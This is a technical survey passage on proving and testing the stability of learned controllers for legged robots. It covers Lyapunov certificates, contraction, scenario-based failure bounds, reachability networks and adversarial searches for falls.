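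Their conditions require V to decrease even under the worst permitted disturbance, except within a small ball around the target. For a pendulum with a motor, they trained a certificate whose region covers 72% of the states considered, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller and 29% for an earlier neural method.

The table combines results from both papers. The Lipschitz method's times cover only the slowest check of a finished certificate, which confirms that V decreases, and were measured on one graphics card. Hyperlyve's times cover the whole learn-and-check cycle on a 64-core processor.

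| System | State dimension | Neural controller | Certificate network | Where V was checked | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Trained with certificate | 2 layers | Level set, minus a ball | Lipschitz | 0.7 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Trained with certificate | 2 layers | Level set, minus a ball | Lipschitz | 13 s |
| Drone moving in a plane | 6 | Trained with certificate | 2 layers | Level set, minus a ball | Lipschitz | 506 s |
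| SCARA industrial arm | 8 | Trained with certificate | 2 layers | Level set, minus a ball | Lipschitz | 9.5 h |
| Pendulum | 2 | Already trained | 8 + 8 units | Box, minus a tiny hole | Hyperlyve | 11 s |
| Two-link arm | 4 | Already trained | 14 + 14 + 14 units | Box, minus a tiny hole | Hyperlyve | 53 min |
| Spread of an epidemic | 10 | None | 8 + 8 + 8 units | Box, minus a tiny hole | Hyperlyve | 77 s |

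The largest system here with a learned controller is the industrial arm, which has eight state variables. The SMT solver dReal, which researchers often use for such checks, had not finished verifying the arm after 12 hours, and alpha-beta-CROWN stopped with an error.

The Lipschitz method takes 38 times as long with six dimensions as with four, and 68 times as long with eight as with six. These are three different machines, so this isn't a reliable trend. But if each further pair of dimensions multiplied the time by 50, a system with 12 dimensions would take almost three years, and the Go2's closed loop has 48.

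Running time depends on more than the number of state variables. The epidemic model has ten and took 77 seconds, while the two-link arm has four and took 53 minutes. The arm's equations contain products of velocities and the sines and cosines of its joint angles, and they also include a controller with four layers of 64 units.

### How much of the region is proved?

A certificate covers only the states from which a run can't leave the checked region, so some of the regions in the table are smaller than they look.

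Yarbrough and colleagues check their conditions throughout a box. For the two-link arm, the box contains all joint angles and velocities within π/8 of the target. An arm that starts at an angle of π/8 and moves outwards immediately leaves the box, and the proof does not cover states outside it. The certificate therefore establishes convergence only from the level sets of V that fit inside the box. Yarbrough and colleagues report that their certified volume is typically much larger than the volume certified by tools that prove a region of attraction, but their checks do not prove that every state in the box converges to the target.

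Wei and colleagues use a level set, but they estimate its level by taking the lowest value of V at sampled states on the edge of the state space. If V is lower somewhere between the samples, the level set touches the edge there and a run could leave the state space. The three checks they time are that V is positive, that it falls, and that the level set contains the small ball around the target. None of these covers the edge between the samples.

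Their algorithm also accepts a condition once it has found the worst case to within a small tolerance, so it isn't strictly sound, because a violation smaller than the tolerance can pass. The harm may be small for the condition that V must fall, because Wei and colleagues require V to fall by a margin that can absorb a small error.

The first stage of the Zubov method estimates the region of attraction, and only the part that the verifier later confirms is proved. Simulating the system from many starting states also gives only an estimate.

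### Language models as a source of certificates

Cao and colleagues replace the trained network with a formula proposed by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For systems that need a controller, the model also proposes a formula for the policy. A program then turns the certificate conditions into mathematical statements that each need their own proof.

Two kinds of tool supply the proofs. An *SMT solver* searches for values that would make a statement false, and proves the statement by establishing that no such values exist. This is quick for polynomials but often fails on functions such as sines and exponentials. *Lean* is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a written proof. The language model writes the proof, and if Lean rejects it, the model receives the error message and tries again. The model can't change the statement it has to prove.

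One example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and equations that contain a cosine and a cube. Every run starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). Both commands must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with commands −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

B is at least zero inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. This circle contains all the starting states and none of the forbidden ones. SMT solvers confirmed both facts and the limits on the commands. They did not prove that B rises everywhere on the circle, which is needed to show that no run can cross it outwards. Only one solver could handle the cosine and the unlimited range of states in this statement, and it ran out of time after 30 seconds. The language model proved the statement in Lean on its third attempt, by showing that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 all the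 way around the circle.

The method proved 81 of 105 systems, averaging about eight minutes per success. SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 statements, and Lean settled the other 43. Combining SMT solvers with Lean matters most for the harder systems. Cao and colleagues designed 14 new systems with five to ten state variables, and the full method proved eight of them, compared with one using SMT solvers alone and one using Lean alone.

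Of the 105 systems, 25 have five or more state variables. Cao and colleagues had to build most of these themselves because they found only 29 in the existing literature and kept just seven. Some of those they dropped were duplicates or close variants. Others were easy problems despite their high dimension, because the extra variables didn't interact with the rest or the controller cancelled everything that made the system nonlinear.

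Lean proofs are about as trustworthy as mathematical proofs get, and these results leave no region around the target unverified. But the policies are short formulas, and the language model is instructed to try a constant or linear controller first. A trained network such as the Go2's, written as a formula, would have about 40,000 constants. The results give no evidence that an SMT solver or a language model could prove the required inequalities for it.

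### Policies that already exist

Certifying an already trained policy is harder than training a policy and its certificate together, because only the certificate can change. If the policy behaves badly in part of the region, no choice of V can certify the whole region, and certification requires a smaller region or a retrained policy.

A trained policy may also miss its target slightly. Suppose that in the first toy loop, training produced u = −0.5x + 0.01 instead of u = −0.5x. The lean now settles at 0.02. With V = x², a body that starts exactly upright goes from V = 0 to V = 0.0001, so the certificate fails even though the policy is still usable. Moving the target to 0.02 repairs the proof, but for a large network someone first has to find the state where the system settles. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the network's output at the target, so that the correction there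 is exactly zero, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't include this step.

Hyperlyve checks finished controllers but can't yet design them. Its largest example with a neural controller is the two-link arm, and that controller was trained with a contraction metric rather than by ordinary reinforcement learning. A contraction metric is another kind of certificate, which shows that neighbouring motions converge. Researchers have also tried it on four-legged robots. So a stability condition had already shaped the arm's controller before Hyperlyve checked it.

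In 2024, Udayan Mandal, Guy Amir and colleagues applied certificates to a deep reinforcement learning controller for docking a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft's state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The researchers replaced a single certificate with a sequence, each covering a simpler part of the problem, and checked them with neural-network verifiers. This proved that the spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. However, a spacecraft drifting in a plane is a much simpler machine than a legged robot.

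Contact with the ground is another obstacle, because footfalls make the robot's state jump. Hyperlyve and the Lipschitz method both require the robot's equations to be smooth, and Cao and colleagues left out systems whose state jumps. The jumps also make F discontinuous, so the argument that V can't get stuck above zero fails unless the certificate meets a stronger condition, such as V falling by at least a fixed fraction at every step.

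A walking robot also has no single state where it should settle, because its legs keep moving. V therefore has to measure how far the robot's state is from a repeating stride.

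## What has been proved about learned controllers for walking robots?

A brief search of papers from June 2025 onwards found the survey by Manganaris and colleagues but no exhaustive verification of a full-body walking policy, meaning a proof that covers every state in some region for a model with all of the robot's joints and footfalls. The search may have missed a paper, but the result is consistent with work on reachable sets and certificates. In that work, the largest closed loops handled with a learned controller have 12 state variables and no footfalls.

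Several groups have nevertheless proved theorems meant for learned controllers on legged robots, and describe the results with words such as "certified" and "provable". Each theorem applies to a particular robot only once somebody has shown that the robot meets the theorem's conditions.

### Judging a gait one step at a time

Because a walking robot's steps repeat, it is enough to look at the robot once per step, for example just before a foot lands, and to count left and right steps as mirror images. The *Poincaré map* P takes the state at one landing to the state at the next:

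next x = P(x).

Steady walking corresponds to a state x* that P maps to itself. P includes both the swing of the leg and the impact of landing, so the jumps in state that cause problems for other methods no longer appear as separate events.

P acts on small deviations from x* like a matrix, whose eigenvalues are the factors by which deviations in certain directions grow or shrink at each step. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) gives the standard test: the gait is stable if and only if every eigenvalue has magnitude below one.

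The linear inverted pendulum is simple enough to test by hand. Suppose its mass is at a height of 0.9 m, so that ω is 3.3 per second, and it takes a step every 0.4 seconds. The growing part of its motion is ξ = p + v/ω, where p is the position of the mass relative to the foot and v is its speed. A step of length u reduces ξ by u, and ξ then grows by a factor of e^(3.3 × 0.4), or about 3.7, before the next landing:

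next ξ = 3.7 · (ξ − u).

If every step has the same length, any error in ξ grows 3.7-fold per step and the pendulum soon falls. If the robot instead lengthens its step by k times the error, the error is multiplied by 3.7 · (1 − k) at each step. The gait is stable for any k between 0.73 and 1.27, and with k = 1 the error disappears in one step. The decaying part of the motion has an eigenvalue of 0.27, so it needs no correction. Because the model is linear, the proof holds for errors of any size, as long as the leg can reach the foothold.

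Because a real robot's equations are nonlinear, the eigenvalues describe only small errors. Larger errors can grow even if the gait passes the test, so the eigenvalues don't show how hard a push the gait can withstand. Anyone can estimate them for a learned gait in simulation by nudging each state variable in turn and recording the robot's state at the next landing. This takes about 70 simulated steps for a humanoid with 70 state variables.

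### From the pendulum to the whole body

*CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a simple model to a full robot. One treats the difference between them as a bounded error. If the robot's ξ at each landing differs from the pendulum's prediction by at most 2 cm, and k = 0.9, the error settles below about 3.2 cm, so the robot stays near the gait without converging to it exactly. The bound must hold in every state the argument covers. The pendulum has weightless legs and a constant height, so someone would first have to prove the bound for a learned policy that swings heavy legs.

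The other way, *hybrid zero dynamics*, makes the controller hold the joints in fixed relations to each other, as AMBER 2's did. This confines the robot's state to a surface with only a few dimensions. Stability on the surface carries over to the whole body if three conditions are met:

- A robot whose state is on the surface stays on it between footfalls.
- A footfall from the surface leads back to the surface.
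- A robot whose state is off the surface approaches it fast enough to outweigh the disturbance from each footfall.

*Stable Walking for Bipedal Locomotion under Foot-Slip via Virtual Nonholonomic Constraints* (2026) applies this kind of argument to a model whose feet can slip. In that work, the designer chooses the surface and builds the controller around it, two steps that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't include.

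In *HALO*, Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026) looked for a surface in data instead. They trained a walking policy for a simulated G1, recorded its state before each footfall and discarded faulty landings, such as those where the foot slid. They then trained three networks together: an encoder that compresses the state to 12 numbers, a decoder that restores the full state, and a network that predicts the 12 numbers at the next footfall. They calculated a quadratic Lyapunov function from the slope of the predicted map at the steady gait, and estimated the function's largest usable level set by random sampling.

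They decoded 2,000 points from this region into full robot states and simulated each one. About 99.9% stayed upright, compared with 75.6% of points from a simple grid around the same gait. The estimate is informative, but the region is not a true region of attraction, which would contain no state from which the robot falls.

The theorem behind the method transfers stability only between states on the surface, and it requires an encoder and decoder that lose no information there, a condition trained networks only approximate. A push can also knock the robot off the surface, and Werner and colleagues write that its return to the surface "remains an assumption". Their test doesn't check this assumption, because the decoder produced every state they simulated, so all of those states lay on the learned surface.

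### A Lyapunov function in the reward

Another approach is to try to achieve stability through training. A *control Lyapunov function* is a function V for which, in every state of a region, some command makes V fall at a required rate. It leaves the choice of command to the policy.

Li and colleagues start from a precomputed reference gait for the G1, which specifies 21 quantities over time, including the position of the centre of mass, the pose of the swinging foot and the arm joint angles. V is a weighted sum of squares and products of the errors in these quantities and in their velocities. The reward has one term that is largest when V is zero and another that penalises the policy whenever V falls too slowly.

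In the toy loop with next x = x + u, let V = x² and require V to at least halve at each step. From a lean of 0.8, V is 0.64, so the next value must be at most 0.32. The policy u = −0.5x gives 0.16 and receives no penalty. The policy u = −0.1x gives 0.52 and receives a penalty for the excess of 0.20. A reward based only on the current error would be the same for both policies at this step, even though the first corrects the lean much faster.

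Li and colleagues don't prove that V is a control Lyapunov function for the humanoid, because they don't show that its motors can always make V decrease. They calculate V's weights as if the controller could directly set the acceleration of each of the 21 quantities, but a robot that can only push against the ground can't always do that.

A physical G1 trained with this reward held its speed about as well with 3.55 kg in a backpack as without it. A policy trained on a hand-tuned reward drifted off the course under the same load and hit a table. The Lyapunov-trained policy also walked a quarter of a mile outdoors without a failure. *Chasing Stability* (Olkin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to running, where reference motions calculated from the robot's full dynamics improved position tracking by up to 1.7 times.

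### Stability of the optimal policy

Olkin and colleagues asked in 2026 whether such a reward guarantees stability. They turned the reward into a cost. Each step costs βV(x), where β is a weight, plus a penalty if V doesn't fall by at least a fraction λ. Let J(x) be the total discounted cost of the best possible policy from state x, with discount factor γ. The proof assumes that some controller can make V fall by the required fraction everywhere in the region, and then takes three steps:

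1. That controller never pays the penalty, so its total cost is at most βV(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). The best policy costs no more, so J(x) is also at most this.
2. The current step costs at least βV(x), which by the first step is at least (1 − γ(1 − λ)) · J(x).
3. J(x) is the cost of the current step plus γ · J(next x). Subtracting the current step's cost leaves J(next x) ≤ (1 − λ) · J(x).

J therefore shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function for the best policy, and the state converges exponentially to the target.

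Rewards used in practice also penalise effort, and a robot that saves effort may correct its errors too slowly. Another theorem allows for such penalties if they are small enough. With γ = 0.99 and V required to fall by 1% per step, the stabilising controller's effort penalty must stay below roughly the penalty on V itself, even close to the target.

These results concern the optimal policy, but training produces an approximation of unknown quality. Olkin and colleagues cover trained policies in a corollary that assumes their commands stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones. The difference then acts like the constant small pushes in the first toy loop, where pushes of up to 0.05 left the lean within 0.1 of upright. If the trained policy can be off by 0.6, the same calculation gives a bound of 1.2, which is too loose to guarantee that the lean stays within the permitted 1. The difference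 can't be measured for a humanoid because nobody knows the optimal policy.

The numerical checks use much simpler systems. Olkin and colleagues calculated near-optimal controllers for a cart balancing a pole and for a *double integrator*, a point whose acceleration the controller sets. Both behaved as the theorems predict. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy for the double integrator and ran it from 2,000 starting states. Every run stayed within the theoretical bound. These runs tested the trained policy but did not prove that it always stays within the bound, even though the double integrator has only two state variables and linear equations.

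They also trained a G1 to follow a periodic gait. When the robot started from a standstill, its error shrank at successive footfalls until it was walking steadily. A gait with a stable Poincaré map would be expected to converge this way, but they report no eigenvalues and no region of attraction. Their theorems describe convergence to a single point without impacts, and they leave footfalls and repeating gaits to future work.

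### A "certified" handstand

*Contraction* is a form of stability in which any two runs of a system approach each other exponentially. Its definition doesn't refer to a target. In the toy loop with next x = 0.5x, runs that start at 0.8 and 0.4 are 0.4 apart, then 0.2, then 0.1.

In a robot, two runs may move apart in ordinary distance before they come together, for instance when a difference in position turns into a difference in velocity. Contraction theory therefore measures gaps with a *metric* M(x), a matrix that weights different directions and can vary with the state. Let A(x) be the matrix that describes how the closed loop stretches or shrinks a tiny gap. The loop contracts at rate α if, at every state,

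AᵀM + MA + (rate of change of M) + αM ≤ 0,

where "≤ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The squared length of every gap, as measured by M, then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network alongside the policy to supply M. This network receives information that only the simulator has, such as the robot's exact position, and isn't needed after training. It outputs a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, so no squared length can be negative. The training algorithm adds a penalty whenever the gap between the robot and its desired trajectory shrinks too slowly.

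In the main task, a Unitree Go1 had to do a handstand on a moving platform, rather than walk, and stay within a circle of radius 0.8 m. Training took about two hours with 4,096 simulated robots. Zinage and colleagues report conflicting failure rates. Their table shows no failures in 2,500 episodes for their method, 20% for a method that adapts to its surroundings, and 99% for the same training algorithm without the penalty. Their text gives 10%, 38% and 89%. Both sets of figures show a large improvement. With a fixed metric instead of a learned one, the robot failed every time. The physical robot also stayed inside the circle in winds of up to 9.6 m/s, although it had not been trained with such winds.

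The word "certified" requires more than this. The contraction condition must hold at every state and for gaps in every direction, while the penalty checks one direction at each state the robot visits. To cover the rest, Zinage and colleagues limit how steeply the outputs of both networks can change and derive a theorem from those limits. In simplified form, the theorem states that the loop contracts if

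C + L − α < 0,

where C is a bound on how strongly the robot's own dynamics stretch or shrink gaps, and L bounds the effects of the policy and of changes in the metric.

The sign of α in this formula is wrong. The contraction condition contains +α, since a faster rate is harder to achieve, and the proof keeps the plus sign until its last step. As printed, the theorem's condition is easier to satisfy for a faster rate. For example, in a system with no controller where x grows at a rate equal to x, any two runs move apart. With M = 1, C is 2 and L is 0, so α = 3 passes the test, but the contraction condition would require 2 + 3 ≤ 0. If the sign is corrected, no system can satisfy the theorem's condition, because C and L are never negative and α is positive, so their sum is always above zero.

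A limit on a function's steepness can support a valid proof if the condition holds with some margin at closely spaced states, as in the Lipschitz method of Wei and colleagues. Training visits too few states to form such a grid. With the published settings, it visits at most 1.5 billion, while a single box in the Go1's 36-dimensional state space has 69 billion corners.

The theorems leave other gaps open too:

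- **Leaving the trained region.** The guarantee covers only the region explored in training, and Zinage and colleagues assume that the robot never leaves it. For a balancing robot, this comes close to assuming that it doesn't fall.
- **Footfalls.** The theorems require smooth dynamics. If a foot lands slightly earlier in one run than in another, it has stopped in the first run while still moving in the second. The gap in velocity jumps even though the runs are almost identical.
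- **The physical robot.** A second theorem bounds how far apart disturbances of limited size can keep two runs. It could cover errors in the simulator if somebody knew their size, but it applies only if the loop already contracts.

Walking raises a further problem when no clock in the policy sets the rhythm. If two identical robots walk with the same gait, one a quarter of a second behind the other, the second robot never catches up. Proofs for such gaits therefore have to ignore differences in timing, as the Poincaré map does.

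*CMR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies contraction to a humanoid's noisy observations. An encoder compresses them, and training adds a penalty when the distance between two compressed states doesn't shrink by a factor κ at the next step. The paper's theorem gives an upper bound on lost reward that is proportional to 1/(1 − κ). For κ = 0.9 this factor is 10, however long the robot walks, whereas the paper's bound without contraction can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem assumes that the compressed states always contract, but training only discourages violations in sampled pairs. The theorem also concerns expected reward, so it doesn't rule out a fall.

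### Model-based walking against learned walking

Because it is hard to prove anything about learned policies, engineers could instead use a controller built from a model and a specification. Gu argues that such a controller gives stronger assurance when the model is accurate and engineers can state the recovery requirement explicitly, especially under severe pushes that take the robot outside the conditions a learned policy was trained on. Reinforcement learning is better suited to complicated contacts that no compact model describes.

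Gu's linear temporal logic planner for Cassie guarantees recovery only for a pendulum model divided into cells. Gu used full-body calculations to remove transitions that Cassie couldn't perform. In simulation, the robot reliably recovered when a push changed its speed by 0.1 m/s. It sometimes failed to recover from larger pushes, mostly when its centre of mass was already moving fast in the direction of the push. The signal temporal logic version later kept Cassie walking on the deck of a ship travelling at up to 20 knots, with uneven blocks on the deck and people pushing the robot.

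Gu compared these planners only with other model-based controllers. The measured comparison with learning comes from a separate experiment on Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics. The model-based controller in that experiment calculates each foothold from a pendulum model and doesn't use temporal logic. Three of the four learned policies first imitated this controller and then improved through reinforcement learning. These three differ in how strongly they kept imitating it during reinforcement learning. The ramp tests took place in the manufacturer's simulator, and the other tests took place on the robot.

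| Controller | Climbed ramps of 10°, 12° and 14° | Top speed on flat ground | Crossed a slippery board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.5 m/s | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 85%, 60%, 0% | Not reported | 0% |
| Imitation first, none later | 100%, 100%, 100% | Over 1.0 m/s, unsafe | 40% |
| Imitation throughout, constant weight | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.1 m/s | 0% |
| Imitation throughout, adjusted weight | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.5 m/s | 100% |

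The best policy was tested on the slippery board only five times, and a better model-based controller might have outperformed the one tested. Still, the model-based controller failed where its model was wrong. The model is a pendulum that keeps a constant height and whose foot never slips, so a proof about it wouldn't have applied on the ramps or the board.

The best policy was trained to imitate the model-based controller, with a weight that depends on how fast the robot's centre of mass moves up or down. The pendulum model assumes no vertical movement. The weight is 5 at zero vertical speed and falls to 0.4 at 0.2 m/s. The policy therefore learns to walk like the model-based controller where the pendulum is a good description, and can learn different movements elsewhere. Gu tested the policy's reliability in trials but did not prove it.

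## What do simulated trials and searches for failures establish?

A simulator can run a walking policy on a full-body model, including foot contacts, without anyone first calculating bounds on the policy's behavior. Engineers can sample starting states and pushes at random and count the falls to get a statistical upper bound on how often the policy fails. They can also look for a counterexample by searching for conditions that make the robot fall.

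### A bound from runs without a failure

Suppose a tester draws each run's starting state, pushes and terrain at random from a fixed distribution, and the policy falls in a fraction q of all such runs. One run succeeds with probability 1 − q, so N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)^N. If q is larger than p, this is less than (1 − p)^N. The tester therefore chooses N so that

(1 − p)^N ≤ δ.

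A policy that fails more often than p then has at most a δ chance of passing all N runs. If all N runs succeed, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most p.

For p = 0.001, this takes 2,995 runs at 95% confidence and 13,809 runs at δ = 10⁻⁶. Cutting the risk of error from one in 20 to one in a million therefore takes less than five times as many runs, while dividing the failure rate p by ten takes ten times as many.

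The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the state dimension, because the formula uses only whether each run passed or failed. A grid for a humanoid would need 10⁷⁰ cells, but 2,995 runs without a failure give the same bound for a humanoid as for a pendulum.

The bound can also allow for some failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use a version for N runs of which k fail:

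sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ δ.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability that a policy with failure rate p fails at most k times in N runs, and setting k = 0 gives the first formula. If one run fails, showing that p is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 4,740 runs.

The tester has to choose N in advance. Someone who plans 2,995 runs, sees a fall and extends the test to 4,740 has had two chances to pass, so the risk of error is higher than δ. An engineer who repairs the policy after a fall needs fresh runs, because the repair may work only on the old ones.

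### What the bound leaves out

A failure rate of 0.001 per run is high for a robot that walks all day. If each run lasts ten seconds, a bound at that rate allows about one fall every 2.8 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without a fall. This is feasible in simulation, where Dao and Fern trained their Go2 policy for more than three times as long, but one physical robot would have to walk continuously for four months. A bound on the failure rate also doesn't limit how severe the rare failures are, because it counts a stumble onto a mat the same as a fall down a staircase.

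A more serious limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. In the toy loop with limited motors and the policy u = −0.7x, the body recovers from every lean smaller than 0.5 in either direction and falls from every larger one. Suppose a tester draws starting leans evenly between −0.5005 and 0.5005. Just under 0.1% of them lead to a fall, and a test of 2,995 runs has about a 5% chance of including none of them. If the robot is then used where starting leans are spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6, one start in six ends in a fall, even though the bound can still be correct for the original range.

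Runs also have to be long enough for failures to appear. A body that starts at 0.5005 drifts outwards so slowly that it doesn't pass the limit of 1 until the 38th step. A tester who stops each run after 30 steps would record all of these starts as successes.

### Learned reachability

Sampling measures how often a policy fails in a region, but someone has to choose the region. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation would give the largest possible safe region, but grid methods work only up to about five dimensions. In 2021, Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced *DeepReach*, which replaces the grid with a neural network. The network takes a state and a time and estimates V, the lowest margin that would occur from then on under the best controller. Training needs no solved examples. The program picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation there,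 and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The network also supplies a policy, which always picks the command that raises V fastest.

The network's errors are dangerous when its V is positive in a state from which the robot will fail. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that the network can err in either direction, so it can wrongly mark rare situations as safe without any warning.

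To correct for this, Lin and Bansal draw random states that the network classifies as safe, simulate the policy from each and count the failures. If there are too many, they raise the threshold so that only states with a larger V count as safe.

The main example has three cars that drive at constant speed and must avoid each other, with nine state variables in all. The test used 3,684,118 simulated runs, the number of failure-free runs that the formula requires for p = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 10⁻¹⁶. A threshold high enough to exclude every failure certified 56% of the state space as 99.999% safe. Accepting some failures raised the certified share to 81% and lowered the safety level to 99.974%. Trying more thresholds on the same runs increases the risk of error, but δ is so small that the risk is still at most 10⁻¹³ after a thousand thresholds.

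The formula comes from *scenario optimisation*, which fits a design to randomly sampled cases and bounds how often it will fail in new ones. Lin and Bansal obtained the same bound from *conformal prediction*, a machine-learning method that bounds a predictor's error by testing it on examples kept out of training. They proved that the common "split" form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem, so the two methods give equally strong guarantees.

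Conformal results can look stronger, however, because people often quote them as an average. After N runs with k failures, the next run succeeds with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over the sets of runs the tester might have drawn. With 2,995 runs and no failures, this bound is 99.97%. The earlier figure of 99.9% is lower because it has to hold for 95% of those sets.

Lin and Bansal also used simulated outcomes to retrain the network, giving extra weight to states it had wrongly classified as safe. The table shows how much of the state space they could then certify as 99.99% safe with δ = 10⁻¹⁶.

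| System | State dimension | Certified before retraining | Certified after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

Sampling can certify only as much as the network has got right, and that doesn't depend on dimension alone. The original network failed completely on the six-dimensional rocket problem with no-go zones but did well on the nine-dimensional cars.

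Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, applied scenario bounds to two simulated racing drones with 12 state variables in total. They used 158 samples and stated a failure rate of at most 10% with 99.9% confidence. They accepted 10% because their program has to draw some of the samples during the flight. One of their two certificates depends on the drone's drift staying within limits at every time step, but the proof bounds the chance of exceeding each limit separately. These chances can add up over 30 steps, so the proof doesn't establish the 10% bound for that certificate. They also state that their bounds apply to the states they sampled, not to the states the drone encounters in flight.

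In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained networks for benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. Their program tries the largest and smallest setting of each motor and compares V at the resulting states, so it doesn't need the slope of V, which networks represent poorly in high dimensions. It also trains backwards from the end of the period, one stretch of time at a time, so that each stretch starts from a finished estimate of the next. An extra penalty for states that the network wrongly classes as safe makes these errors rarer but doesn't bound how many remain, so a guarantee still requires separate sampling or a verifier. Jang and Xiao also train against such errors, by searching for counterexamples and starting with a cautious safe set that grows during training.

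In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom. The network estimates the worst moment ahead under the robot's present policy rather than under the best possible controller, which is the right estimate for checking a finished policy. They simulated runs in which a random event drives the robot towards danger, on flat ground, on slopes and stairs, and among moving obstacles. On the physical robot, a headlight turned red when the network predicted a violation. To grade the predictions, they labelled any run that ended safely as safe for ever. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, which would bias the labels, much as the 30-step test does in the toy loop.

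### Searching for a fall

Random runs consist mostly of uneventful walking. *Falsification* uses the result of each run to choose the next one. The robustness score of signal temporal logic can guide this choice because it measures how close a run came to breaking the specification. The search moves towards lower scores and stops when it finds a negative one, which means the run broke the specification.

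In the toy loop with limited motors, the score for "the lean never exceeds 1" is 1 minus the largest lean in the run. A start at 0.4 scores 0.6 and a start at 0.45 scores 0.55, so the search moves outwards and soon passes 0.5. Random sampling between −0.5005 and 0.5005 would need about a thousand runs, on average, to find a fall. But the score wouldn't help if training had left a wrong command in a very narrow band of leans, because runs that stay outside the band would give no hint of it.

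Failures of a walking robot are harder to search for because the disturbance can change at every time step. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, therefore trained a second neural network, the *adversary*, to make the robot fall. It receives the same observations as the walking policy and outputs a disturbance fifty times a second. Its reward falls for every time step that the robot stays up, and rises when the robot tilts, shakes or overloads its motors. Like a robustness score, these extra terms measure progress towards a failure before it happens. Shi and colleagues also penalised abrupt changes in the adversary's output, because real disturbances rarely jump between extremes.

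The adversary first attacked a simple policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, and made the robot fall every time. Four standard tests, with random constant pushes, repeated pushes and short impacts, caused no fall in 1,000 trials. By the formula, 1,000 trials of one test without a fall show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.3%. This bound is consistent with the adversary's results because random pushes almost never arrive in the order that topples the robot.

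The second target was a much stronger policy, from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. Shi and colleagues limited the adversary to small disturbances:

- requested speeds of up to 0.5 m/s in any horizontal direction, and turns of up to 0.5 radians per second
- errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own orientation
- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet

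Combining commands with orientation errors of up to 3° toppled the robot on flat ground, both in simulation and on the physical machine. The attack failed in both when these errors were limited to 2°. The 3° limit is realistic because the robot's actual estimation errors reached almost 3° during an ordinary indoor walk. No attack using a single kind of disturbance succeeded within the limits tested, but every combination of two did, so an engineer who tested each kind separately would have passed the policy.

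Shi and colleagues then retrained the policy, with a 5% chance that the adversary would replace the usual random disturbances. New adversaries could no longer topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. Retraining barely affected normal walking, changing average speed errors by less than 0.01 m/s.

The same method also caused a fall in a simulated Unitree A1 whose controller plans its motion with a model, so the weakness isn't limited to neural networks.

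### When the search finds nothing

Some of the searches by Shi and colleagues failed on policies they knew to be vulnerable. In one, they rewarded the adversary for lowering the walking policy's reward, a common choice in this kind of training. The adversary learned to make the robot track its speed badly and strain its motors, but never made it fall. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple policy with joysticks, and only three succeeded. The fastest of the three took 4 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary under similar limits.

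A failed search therefore shows only that one method, with a certain budget and certain limits on the disturbance, didn't find a fall. It doesn't provide a failure rate, because the formula for clean runs requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a guided search chooses each run based on earlier ones. A tester who wants a failure rate has to run fresh random trials after the search.

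The failed search against the retrained policy is stronger evidence than most because the same method had made the original policy fail. Testers can also try a search on a policy with a known weakness. Shi and colleagues trained one without any sideways pushes, and the first adversary toppled it with pushes to the left. After retraining, a second adversary toppled it with pushes to the right, a weakness the first had missed. Each adversary tends to settle on a single strategy, and Shi and colleagues offer no guarantee that repeated attacks find every weakness.

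### Bad behaviour behind a good average

Failures can go unnoticed even in much simpler systems. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard studied controllers for a pendulum and for a cart that has to swing up a pole. The controllers earned high average rewards, but a directed search found many starting states from which the system behaved badly for a very long time, and in some cases forever, as when the pendulum never settled upright.

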